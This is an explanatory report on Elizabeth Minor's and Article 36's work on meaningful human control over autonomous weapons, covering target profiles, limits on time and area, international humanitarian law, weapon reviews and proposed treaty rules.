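# Elizabeth Minor on meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

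## What is meaningful human control, and what is Minor's part in it?

Meaningful human control is a term from the international debate about autonomous weapons, which use sensors to determine where and when to strike. It refers to the understanding, limits and judgement that people must keep over a weapon's use of force. Article 36, a small British non-profit, introduced the phrase in April 2013 and specified that people must have this control over each individual attack.

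Elizabeth Minor worked on meaningful human control for years as an adviser at Article 36. In August 2025 she became head of policy at Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. She has mainly worked on explaining the concept to governments and turning it into rules that states could adopt. She did not originate it, and much of it comes from colleagues and collaborators, above all Richard Moyes of Article 36.

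### How the weapons work

Minor defines autonomous weapons systems by the process they follow, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, her April 2023 submission to a House of Lords inquiry, she described three steps. Sensors gather information, a computer calculates whether it matches a "target profile", and if it does, the system applies force without a person having set the specific target, time and place. A target profile is an encoded pattern that represents what the user wants to hit. In *Laws for LAWS*, Minor (2023) gave as examples a heat shape, a radar signature and an object of a certain weight.

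Armies already own weapons that use sensors to select what they strike. In a May 2014 memorandum for diplomats, Article 36 described two of them. Sensor-fused weapons such as the SMArt 155 search an area for a defined signal, for instance the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The commander positions the search area when firing but has no further control, and the weapon strikes the first object in the area whose signal matches. The British Brimstone anti-tank missile compares radar returns with a stored signature and keeps searching until it finds a match or destroys itself.

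In these cases, a user may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. The commander chooses an area and a profile, but which vehicle triggers the strike depends on what is in that area when the sensors pass over it. Minor takes this point from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wrote in 2021 that the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target or the precise timing and location of the strike.

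The profile also adds uncertainty because it is only a proxy. Article 36 warned that a sensor-fused weapon could strike a tractor, a lorry or a school bus, since these have warm engines too. In 2014 neither the manufacturers nor the states that owned such weapons had published which civilian objects might fit the profiles. Brimstone's users faced this problem in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each engagement until impact. The missile also gained extra mechanisms for human oversight of the final target.

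Minor's definition is deliberately broad. Her examples of sensor-based weapons include anti-personnel landmines and missile-defence systems, neither of which needs artificial intelligence. She also wants to drop the word "lethal", which diplomats usually put before "autonomous weapons systems", because death is a possible outcome of using any weapon, not a feature of particular ones. She supports a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some of the systems her definition covers and regulate the use of the rest.

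Accounts of newer systems can quickly go out of date. Writing in *Code and Conflict* in May 2025, Minor judged from public information that humans still directly controlled target selection and the use of force in drones advertised as having autonomous features. By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), armed forces were deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine.

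### The forum, and a confusing name

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons which injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its members first held informal meetings of experts, and by November 2017 they were meeting as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group's later mandate, ending in 2026, was to formulate elements of an international instrument. The chair organised that work around successive drafts, called the "rolling text". The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and Minor says Russia has done most of the blocking in recent years.

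According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, the organisation Article 36 takes its name from article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. That provision obliges states to check whether the law would forbid the use of a new weapon, a procedure lawyers call weapon review. The organisation, a small team of policy experts in Britain and Geneva, has also written a good deal about weapon reviews, so this report uses a capital letter for the organisation and lower case for the provision.

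### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in criticism of British policy. On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and had considered this entirely legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared the promise with the note and pressed the government to explain what it meant by human control.

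The word "meaningful" is needed because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. If that is enough for human control, then every weapon is under human control and the minister's promise rules out nothing. Article 36 therefore listed further requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why any object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

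Article 36 applied these requirements to individual attacks because commanders make their legal judgements attack by attack under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. One attack may involve several target objects. But if a system carries out several attacks by itself, each requiring a new assessment of the target and its surroundings, the control someone exercised at the start is no longer very meaningful.

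The 2013 paper has no named author. Laura Boillot (2013) posted it on Article 36's website on 19 April. Four days later, when Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, it publicised the paper in a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). IBTimes UK's article on the launch, *Rage Against The Machines*, quoted Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, calling for a policy "requiring meaningful human control over every individual attack". Minor's name does not appear on the paper, the web post, the press release or the article.

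Like Article 36 itself, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) named Article 36 as the source of the term in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), though Moyes was among the experts it had consulted. UNIDIR found the older phrase "human control" in a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin and in a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. It also noticed that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control". Without those words, two delegates could agree on meaningful human control while one meant control over the weapon and the other meant control over each attack.

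### Two premises and four elements

Article 36 soon took the phrase from London to Geneva. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) described a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information, an example that has been associated with the idea ever since. Engineers would say this person is "in the loop", but the person has no real control.

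The example became half of a short argument in April 2016. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for CCW delegates, derived the requirement from two premises:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense.

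If using force without any human control is unacceptable, and blindly pressing a button does not count as control, then some substantive human control is necessary. The word "meaningful" marks the threshold for sufficient control. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Moyes said openly that exactly where to set it was a matter for negotiation.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about machines with no human control at all; Article 36 said in 2014 that no state was likely to argue for a weapon that roams at will and kills without reporting back. The claim about the button matters more because it also applies to systems other than autonomous weapons. A decision-support system suggests targets for a person to approve, so formally a human decides every time. Minor wrote in 2025 that strikes which follow nominal approval of machine-generated target lists are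 not very different from strikes by an autonomous weapon outside meaningful human control. This conclusion follows directly from Roff and Moyes's claim about the button.

Roff and Moyes then looked at what strengthens human control over technology in general, and arrived at four key elements:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. It should function as expected, break down without catastrophe, and allow its users to understand what it is doing.
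- Accurate information for the user on the outcome sought, on the technology, and on the context of use.
- Timely human judgement and action, with scope for timely intervention once the system is running. A person should start the system while the information behind that choice is still relevant.
- Accountability to a certain standard, which covers the people who use the system and also the organisations that produce it.

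The word "judgement" in that list comes from a companion paper. Roff and Moyes wrote only of "timely human action", but Article 36's background paper for Moyes's presentation at the same meeting has "timely human judgement and action". Article 36's web page for that paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, credits the thinking to work with Roff, which the Future of Life Institute funded through a grant to Arizona State University.

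The requirements for information, action and accountability date from 2013. The requirement on the technology itself was added later, and it is not enough by itself. Moyes's background paper treats predictability as depending mainly on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings, so a system that passes every test on the range may still be hard to predict in a crowded street.

The element of intervention is loosely defined. Roff and Moyes allowed that intervention might come from "another system, process, or human", and that "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days, so an automatic cut-off could qualify. The background paper states only that some capacity to intervene may be necessary when a system operates over a longer period. None of the four elements comes with a figure for how much is enough, and most of the later argument starts from that omission.

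### Minor's roles and texts

Before she worked on autonomous weapons, Minor was at Oxford Research Group and Every Casualty, researching how to record the casualties of armed conflict. At Article 36, she also covered armed drones, explosive weapons in populated areas and nuclear weapons, according to Forum on the Arms Trade's *Elizabeth Minor*. Her name appears on several kinds of text about human control, but not always as the author.

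Article 36's discussion paper of November 2017, *Autonomous weapon systems*, is the one most easily misattributed to Minor. It names no author, but Minor (2017) presented it as a new paper "from Article 36" in a web post under her byline, *Evaluating 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes*. The paper repeats the four elements of 2016, turns them into questions that a state could ask when it reviews a new weapon, and links those reviews to a new legal duty to ensure human control. These are the organisation's positions. Minor may have helped to write them, but her byline on the post does not establish that.

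Minor wrote *Laws for LAWS* alone, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published it through its New York office in February 2023. In it she showed that many states, including some with a military interest in autonomy, had come to accept the two-tier approach, and she urged willing states to begin making law outside the CCW. Even here she drew some of her concepts from Moyes, referring the reader to his 2019 paper for the idea of a target profile.

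Her evidence to the House of Lords followed in April 2023. She signed it as an adviser at Article 36 and wrote as "we". It is a good statement of what she defends, but she took its most detailed part from a colleague. This part is a list of questions for the British government, such as whether it would accept a system that identifies people as targets by their biometrics. She says Article 36 had set out these questions in 2019, and the publication she cites is again by Moyes.

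A year later, both spoke at a conference Austria held in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* describes their contributions separately. Moyes discussed the limits on use that make control possible in practice. Minor (2024) addressed the politics in *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*. Speaking on 30 April, she told states that they already knew what a treaty should look like and should start negotiating one in a forum where "a highly militarised minority" could not block progress. She also asked for a specific prohibition on systems that target people.

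Minor again wrote alone for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung in *Code and Conflict* (May 2025), the fullest of her signed texts on where meaningful human control stood politically. She names two central concerns, the erosion of that control and digital dehumanisation, which is the reduction of people to data that others then use to make decisions or take actions that harm them. She does not think that rules on control would settle every objection to autonomous weapons. Her signed work adds little to the analysis of control itself in the papers of 2014 and 2016. Its additions mostly concern law and diplomacy, including which rules to pursue, with which states and in which forum.

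When *Code and Conflict* appeared, Minor was still an adviser at Article 36 and represented it on the international steering group of Stop Killer Robots. In August 2025 she moved from Article 36, a founding member of the coalition, to the coalition's central staff, where she has to write on behalf of all its more than 300 member organisations. Stop Killer Robots published *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) under her name. The article covers the CCW's annual meeting that November, where the number of countries that said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text reached 46. The coalition's August 2026 paper, which pressed states to open those negotiations by the end of the year, names no author but lists Minor as the contact.

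## What must people understand, limit and decide for control to be meaningful?

In her evidence to the House of Lords, Minor defined meaningful human control as requiring users to understand well enough what effects a system will have where they use it, including which intended and unintended objects fall within its target profile. Users must also limit how long the system runs and how large an area it covers, so that they can apply legal rules. Her questions to the British government, taken from Moyes, include a further requirement that someone make a legal judgement close enough in time to the strike for it still to fit the circumstances. Together, these requirements largely overlap with the four key elements of 2016, but are written from the perspective of the person using the weapon.

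### Understanding what triggers the weapon

A gunner who fires an ordinary shell picks a place and a time, whereas a sensor-based weapon needs a description of what to strike. In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), Moyes described this as the difference between applying force to a "where and when" and to a "what".

Moyes's simplest case is a pressure mine. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off when something heavier than about 10 kilograms compresses a spring. Weight is its only proxy for an enemy soldier, so other people, animals and vehicles set it off too. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms reacts to far fewer things, though a bus would still trigger it as readily as a tank. At the other extreme, a weapon programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships would react to little else.

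Commanders need to know what a weapon's sensor values mean in practice, though Moyes does not expect them to know the values themselves. They depend on the people who test the weapon to tell them this. Suppose a weapon reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general. If the testers try it only on armoured vehicles and then report that it targets armoured vehicles, they mislead the commander, because nobody has checked what it does with lorries. Commanders also have to know the area, because when a weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are around.

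Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Article 36 Podcast episode 2*, explained why designers are reluctant to remedy this with a narrower target profile. A tank at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree may fail to match a very narrow profile, and then an expensive munition destroys itself without hitting a target. Minor said that some governments hope instead to program in things the weapon must spare, such as ambulances, but she saw engineering and legal problems with that. Moyes had set out the main legal problem in 2019. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but a weapon of this kind would spare only what is on its list, so civilians would in effect have to identify themselves.

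Machine learning makes unintended matches harder to foresee. An engineer who writes a heat-shape profile by hand knows the shape and can ask what else has it. If a system learns the profile from examples, nobody may know which features trigger a match. Moyes asked listeners to imagine a system that is extremely good at recognising tanks. Its test results show how often it detects a tank when one is present, but much less about what else it would classify as a tank. Those other objects may not look like tanks to a person.

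A commander who knows only a learned profile's average error rate cannot foresee what in a particular village might set the weapon off. This does not show that learned profiles make more mistakes than handwritten ones, and some may well make fewer.

Article 36 has not drawn one fixed conclusion from this. Moyes (2019) listed learned profiles as possible grounds for a prohibition where commanders do not know which characteristics actually trigger force. In an unsigned submission to the UN in May 2024, *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 wanted states to agree the general rule first. Users would have to understand any system sufficiently, and systems that made this impossible would be illegal to use. Whether a particular learned profile of a tank met that rule would be decided later, case by case.

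If a profile changed after launch, the commander would have judged the attack using one profile while the weapon struck using another. Minor called this prospect "deeply problematic". Moyes does not object to changing profiles between uses, provided someone has approved the new one and the commander understands it.

Minor (2024), in *No reason to delay negotiations*, told the GGE that the rolling text left out users' functional understanding of systems and their context. By March 2026 the draft included measures to support this understanding, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed. But Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft no longer called on states to make a system's effects adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. This omission matters if the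 argument about machine learning is right, since it is hard to see how users could understand effects that nobody can explain to them.

### Limiting time and area

Someone can fully understand a profile without knowing what will be in the area when the sensors pass over it. In an Article 36 podcast episode recorded in March 2021, Moyes described area and duration as proxies for how well a user can understand the context. In Article 36's opening episode, he gave the example of existing weapons that scan a few hectares for a few seconds. A commander can make an informed judgement about a search that limited. If the same sensor searched a much wider area for much longer, the weapon could become uncontrollable without any change to its technology.

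Neither Minor nor Moyes proposes a numerical limit on area or duration. They think environments and systems differ too much for one, so the duty would be to limit both enough for the user to make a meaningful legal judgement. Minor accepts that the kind of place matters, because some weapons endanger more civilians in populated areas. But she distrusts exceptions for the open sea or the desert. She said that such places are not empty, and that people often cite them as theoretical examples to permit practices elsewhere.

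In *Laws for LAWS*, Minor compared anti-personnel mines with missile-defence systems, both of which armies have used for decades. She says mines go on harming civilians long after they were laid because they stay active indefinitely and have a wide target profile. Missile-defence systems are far faster and more complex, but militaries reduce the danger by limiting when and where they operate. As Moyes described it, the commander points the system at a particular area of sky, switches it on, watches for civilian air traffic and can switch it off. A weapon's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to how much control people have over it, since mines are among the crudest sensor-based weapons and also among the least controlled.

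Mines stay where soldiers put them, which should make the area easy to control, but armies lost track of where they had laid them. Missile-defence systems have hit civilian aircraft in error because the aircraft also fit the systems' target profiles. Minor calls this unusual, given how tightly operators normally restrict these systems, and attributes it to the profiles.

People also have very little time to react once a missile-defence system is running. Minor answers that they do most of the judging beforehand, by activating it only briefly and in a specific setting. Moyes was less sure that rules on duration would deal with a user who has too little time or information to decide, which he called "an interesting boundary issue". Article 36's 2024 submission nevertheless lists missile defence among the systems that states should regulate rather than prohibit. Users can understand what triggers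 it and can limit where and how long it operates, and it targets weapons rather than people.

### Judging each attack

Minor considers time limits important partly because legal judgements go out of date. A commander judges an attack lawful based on the facts at launch, but the longer the weapon waits before striking, the more likely it is that people or vehicles have moved into the area. Minor therefore ties limits on time and area to the individual attack. In her evidence to the Lords, she also asked whether users should set the number of strikes a system can carry out within one attack.

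The amount of fresh judgement a strike needs depends on its target. In a 2019 statement to the CCW, iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, compared two systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision could be enough for the interceptor. The counterattack requires someone to understand the situation at the source and make a legal judgement about it, since the launcher might be next to a block of flats.

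Much depends on human judgement, and Article 36 explained in its 2017 paper that control is the means by which that judgement reaches the machine. Suppose a commander judges, correctly, that a valley contains three tanks and no civilians. The judgement affects the strike only if the weapon's settings reflect it, for instance through a boundary that stops the weapon from drifting into the next valley. Control also includes work that other people do long before the attack, such as designing the interface. In Article 36's *Statement on human control to the UN discussions on autonomous weapons* (2019), Moyes separated "control by design", which concerns how a system functions in the abstract, from "control in use".

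Nobody has absolute control over any weapon, because shells miss and intelligence is sometimes wrong. Article 36 accepted in 2017 that using weapons already involves substantial uncertainty, and Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that absolute control is not required. But the uncertainty has to be small and familiar enough for a commander to take it into account when deciding whether to attack.

### The questions of 2017, and how the answers interact

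Article 36 wrote its 2017 questions for officials reviewing a new weapon. They are more detailed than anything in Minor's signed texts:

- Are the components that identify, select and strike targets predictable, reliable and transparent enough? Reviewers should look at how the system categorises targets as well as how it performs in tests.
- Is the target profile specific enough, and do people understand it? Reviewers should establish which military objects, other objects and people fall within it, how thoroughly the developers have tested the matching, and what might make it less reliable in other surroundings.
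- Can the commander restrict the area enough to assess the strikes that may happen there?
- Can the commander restrict the time enough? Circumstances might change in the meantime and make a strike ineffective, undesirable or illegal.
- Do people understand the weapon's physical effects, and are those effects appropriate when the exact time and place of a strike are uncertain?
- Once the system is active, how long can it run, how often can it strike, and what does it report back? Can the commander switch it off or change its settings?
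- Do the system and the procedures around it allow for command responsibility, and does someone also answer for its technical performance?

A precise weapon can still cause extensive damage. Minor gives the example of a precision-guided 2,000-pound bomb, which lands exactly where its user wants and destroys the entire building. The question about physical effects is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that precise weapons are safe.

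Article 36 set no minimum standard for any of these questions, and noted that some of the answers affect one another. For example, a system with broad target profiles might have to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter operating time than one with much narrower profiles.

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that stays over an area until something matches its target profile, then dives on it. Minor discusses real ones, including the Kargu-2, whose use in Libya a UN panel reported in 2021, and the KUB, which Russia has used in Ukraine. The KUB reportedly uses AI to identify objects visually, and she fears that such features will make its effects harder for operators to predict. The next paragraphs use an invented loitering munition, with invented numbers, as an example.

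A commander sends the invented munition over a valley of 4 square kilometres for 10 minutes, to find one type of military radar. The valley contains no civilian vehicles at launch. In this region they arrive at a rate of 1.5 per square kilometre per hour, so on average one will turn up during the attack. One civilian vehicle in 100 carries equipment that happens to match the profile. The expected number of unintended matches is then:

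arrival rate × area × time × share that matches = 1.5 × 4 × 1/6 × 1/100 = 0.01

The table changes the profile, the area and the time one by one, and then combines a broad profile with tighter limits.

| Setting | Area | Time | Civilian vehicles that match | Expected unintended matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 km² | 10 minutes | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| Broader profile (any warm engine) | 4 km² | 10 minutes | All | 1 |
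| Larger area | 400 km² | 10 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Longer time | 4 km² | 10 hours | 1 in 100 | 0.6 |
| Broader profile, tighter limits | 0.4 km² | 1 minute | All | 0.01 |

The bottom row shows the trade-off Article 36 had in mind. The profile matches a hundred times as many civilian vehicles, but the commander has cut both area and time to a tenth, so the expected number of mistakes returns to its original level.

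The sum is crude because it counts only vehicles that arrive after launch and treats every way of losing control as the same. With the broader profile, the commander can still see the whole valley but no longer knows whether the munition will hit the radar or the first lorry to drive in. With the larger area, the munition may well find a radar of the right type that the commander has never seen, perhaps beside a clinic. With the longer time, the commander knew the valley well at launch, but ten hours later the crew may have surrendered or families may have camped next to the radar. A video link and a recall command would restore some control here, for as long as the link works and someone is watching.

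If machine learning produced the target profile, nobody may know what share of civilian vehicles would match it outside test conditions. The commander then cannot work out how far to reduce the weapon's area and time of operation to compensate.

### When a person approves a machine's list

With a decision-support system, the person who approves a suggested target also decides when and where to strike, so there is no long search over a wide area to limit. Meaningful control then depends almost entirely on the quality of that person's judgement.

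In *Code and Conflict*, Minor applied this to Gaza, citing two investigations by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, which reported that Israel had used such systems since 2023 to generate large lists of people and objects to strike. She wrote that the systems produced targets so quickly that the chance of a deliberate or even lawful decision on each would have been very low. She therefore likens nominal approval to having no meaningful control. At the Vienna conference in April 2024, Minor had already named the "quest for speed" as part of the problem.

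In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described the software in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law.

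The dispute is largely about what the analysts did. A directive that requires independent checks does not show that people carried them out properly under pressure, and Minor relied on press reports, not records of individual decisions. Research on automation bias gives at least a general reason to worry. In a statement to the GGE, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) cited findings that people defer more to a machine's suggestions as the system becomes more autonomous, and warned that human control could become merely "nominal" as a result.

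Minor does not call decision-support systems autonomous weapons systems, despite the resemblance. In August 2024 she accepted a clarification in the rolling text that the definition excludes systems that are not weapons. Other delegations had given decision-support systems as the example. The boundary depends on how people use the equipment. In its 2024 submission, Article 36 points out that an armed drone is not part of an autonomous weapons system while an operator directs it against a specific target, but becomes part of one when it takes its instructions from a separate computer and sensors. Minor noted in 2025 that a decision-support system could likewise become a component of an autonomous weapon.

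Minor's proposed treaty would therefore not stop an officer from approving a machine's list without thinking, a problem she has left to other rules. At the same August 2024 session, she challenged the states that promote "responsible use" of military AI in other forums to state their criteria and say whether current practice met them. If the states could not answer there, she said, further international responses would clearly be necessary.

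## Why does she think existing law is not enough?

Soldiers already have to follow rules when they choose targets, and several governments think those rules cover autonomous weapons well enough. Minor worries that the people who apply the rules will know too little about what their weapons are going to strike, though she does not object to the rules themselves.

### What the law asks of a commander

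Three principles of IHL matter most here. Distinction requires commanders to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects, and forbids attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, keep civilian harm low and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

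Whether something is a military objective can change within minutes. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army is using it for that. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to make such judgments before the sensors have picked the targets.

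### The argument about stretched attacks

Minor made the argument in her 2023 evidence to the House of Lords. Parts of it go back to unsigned remarks that Article 36 gave at a CCW meeting in April 2015. Put together, the steps are:

1. The law addresses people. A machine can calculate, but it cannot make a legal judgement, so the people who use it have to.
2. People apply the targeting rules attack by attack, so an attack must have limits in time and space, or a commander could not gather the information needed to judge it.
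3. IHL gives no guidance on how long an individual attack may last or how large an area it may cover.
4. Autonomy can stretch both, while target profiles also become more complex.
5. Commanders then base their legal judgements on what Minor calls "more and more diluted understandings" of where, when and to what the weapon will apply force.

She concludes that states need a new rule to keep legal judgement "sufficiently granular and contextually informed", and she expects the law as a whole to weaken without one. This could happen without anyone openly breaking a rule. A commander could send a weapon over a whole province for a day, call that one attack, and sincerely claim to have judged it lawful.

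The third step is the easiest to challenge. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not specify when one attack ends and another begins. The ICRC considers each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages something to be a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. On this reading, the user must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time, would be lawful. Extending the operation therefore gives the commander no advantage, because it adds possible strikes until nobody could honestly be satisfied that all of them would be lawful. If this reading is right, IHL already limits duration and area, though without giving a figure.

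But the ICRC acknowledges that views diverge on what counts as an attack, and whether a strike is legal can depend on which view is used. Suppose a weapon is going to destroy ten radars in a day, one of them next to a clinic. If the whole day counts as one attack, the commander can weigh the expected harm at the clinic against the advantage of destroying all ten. If the strikes count as ten unrelated attacks, the advantage of destroying the radar by the clinic has to justify that harm by itself.

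Several states, including Britain and the United States, hold that commanders should assess military advantage over an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this when the strikes belong together, as in an assault on an air-defence system, but insists that the whole must still be a finite event with defined limits. Minor's third step is therefore easiest to defend if it claims only that IHL may well imply limits on an attack, that states do not agree on them, and that autonomous weapons make that disagreement more dangerous.

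### Do the existing rules suffice?

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. In 2023 Minor attributed the same view of the law to the British government. In *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, Minor (2024) urged the incoming Labour government to drop that view. She was particularly troubled that the previous government had called a possible treaty "a threat to UK defence interests".

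There are good arguments that IHL suffices. It applies to any technology, and it already bans weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. ASIL Insights (2025) lists inability to comply with IHL among the grounds on which existing law prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty, says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain would amount to "blind firing" and so be illegal today. It also describes the new limits it recommends as grounded in existing rules, so a government could fairly ask why it should spend years negotiating to repeat them. Minor's own argument starts from the premise that the law binds people, which also supports this view, because it implies that a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it may hit is already in breach.

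The ICRC replies that states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, so writing the limits down would give armies and manufacturers legal certainty. Minor similarly told the Lords in 2023 that there was no international agreement on how best to uphold IHL with these weapons.

She also argued that if states do not write rules, the armies that use autonomous weapons, including those of adversaries that Britain worries about, will set the norms by their behaviour. She called the British position a "holding pattern" and recalled that earlier governments had held out similarly over other weapons, then changed their minds once other states began negotiating. These are political reasons to want a treaty, but they do not show a gap in existing law. By May 2025 Minor placed Britain among the states that broadly supported a two-tier approach but had mixed views on whether to make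 it law.

In October 2017, the Dutch government described meaningful human control as "a standard deriving from existing legislation and practices", and argued partly on that basis that states did not need to write a specific rule. Article 36 replied in an endnote to its November 2017 paper that states should make the principle explicit even if it is already implicit in the law, because autonomy threatens to erode the understanding of established legal terms.

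This reply is a major concession, because if the Dutch were right about the law in 2017, a new rule would not change commanders' legal duties at the time. It would guard against governments later interpreting the law as if it lacked the requirement, for example by accepting ever longer operations as single attacks. By July 2024, Minor counted the Netherlands among the NATO members that supported a binding instrument.

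### What weapon reviews can and cannot do

Governments that see no need for a treaty often point to weapon reviews. In 2015 Britain described them as a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing".

Article 36 explained in its 2017 paper why weapons reviews are not enough on their own. Reviewers check a new weapon against existing rules and have no authority to make new ones. Suppose a reviewer finds that commanders cannot restrict a weapon's search area. A rule on human control would make that finding a reason to reject the weapon or restrict its use, but without one the reviewer has no specific basis for raising it.

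Article 36 wanted reviews to enforce a new duty to ensure human control. Reviewers would also have to look again at weapons they had already approved, since a software update can change how people control them.

A year earlier, in *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Minor (2016) introduced a briefing paper with more practical objections. The paper names no author. Article 36 knew of fewer than thirty states with review procedures. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. Only some reviewers take human rights law into account. The known teams are small and consist largely of lawyers, who may lack the expertise to assess complex technical systems. Article 36 also noted a lack of evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. The count of states is now ten years old, but secrecy and inconsistency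 would remain problems even if many more states held reviews.

Reviews also take place before forces use a weapon, so they cannot settle everything. A reviewer considers how an army would normally use the weapon, whereas the targeting rules apply to each attack. In its 2015 remarks, Article 36 asked what would ensure that forces later used a weapon only as intended, for instance if a reviewer had approved it only for defence.

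The 2016 briefing advised states to keep work on weapon reviews separate from the talks on autonomous weapons, partly because that work would divert effort from an international agreement. By 2017, Article 36 was willing to combine the two, provided states also adopted the duty. The ICRC likewise considers reviews essential but no substitute for international limits, although it thinks a rigorous review should already produce many of those limits.

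### The rules Article 36 proposed in 2024

In its May 2024 submission to the UN, Article 36 set out what a treaty should contain. People who use autonomous weapons would have three duties:

- to understand the system sufficiently, including what would trigger it to apply force;
- to evaluate sufficiently the context in which they would use it;
- to limit how long and over what area it functions, sufficiently to apply existing legal rules in a meaningful way.

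The treaty would ban systems that nobody can use while meeting these duties. It would also ban using autonomous weapons to target people directly. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to the duties. Article 36 said this two-tier approach had become the predominant one in international discussions.

The third duty addresses the problem of stretched attacks. Article 36 applied it to the time and area in which the *system* functions, so an army could not avoid it by calling a day-long search a single attack. The word "sufficiently" still requires a lot of judgement, some of which Article 36 would leave to weapon reviews.

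The ICRC wants tighter limits that would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Such objects stay military, unlike a requisitioned vehicle, which an army can return to civilian use. Article 36's three duties don't restrict the types of object that can be struck. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the restriction to objects military by nature had been in earlier versions of the rolling text but was missing from the GGE's draft report.

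### Why control is not the whole answer

A commander might send an autonomous weapon over a short stretch of trench for one minute, knowing exactly what will trigger it and that no civilians are nearby. The weapon's target profile describes a human body. This use could meet all three of Article 36's duties, but Minor would still want to prohibit it.

Minor thinks existing law is not enough because international humanitarian law (IHL) does not address digital dehumanisation. She told the Lords that targeting people automatically means treating them as objects, which undermines their dignity and human rights. Giving the commander more control does not change this. Minor said that civilian law has begun to address harms from automated decisions, citing the European Union's data protection rules and its AI Act, and argued that the need for such protection was greater where those decisions could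 kill.

Minor also warned that systems could kill people based on encoded indicators of gender or race. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) asked what existing data developers would use to build profiles of people. Testing might expose some of this bias and help engineers reduce it, but the objection about dignity would apply equally to an unbiased system.

The ICRC bases its case for the same ban mainly on IHL. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it only as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A lawful target can also become a protected person within seconds, long after the commander made the last legal judgement. Swarms of such weapons might leave no survivors, and IHL forbids conducting hostilities on that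 basis. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations.

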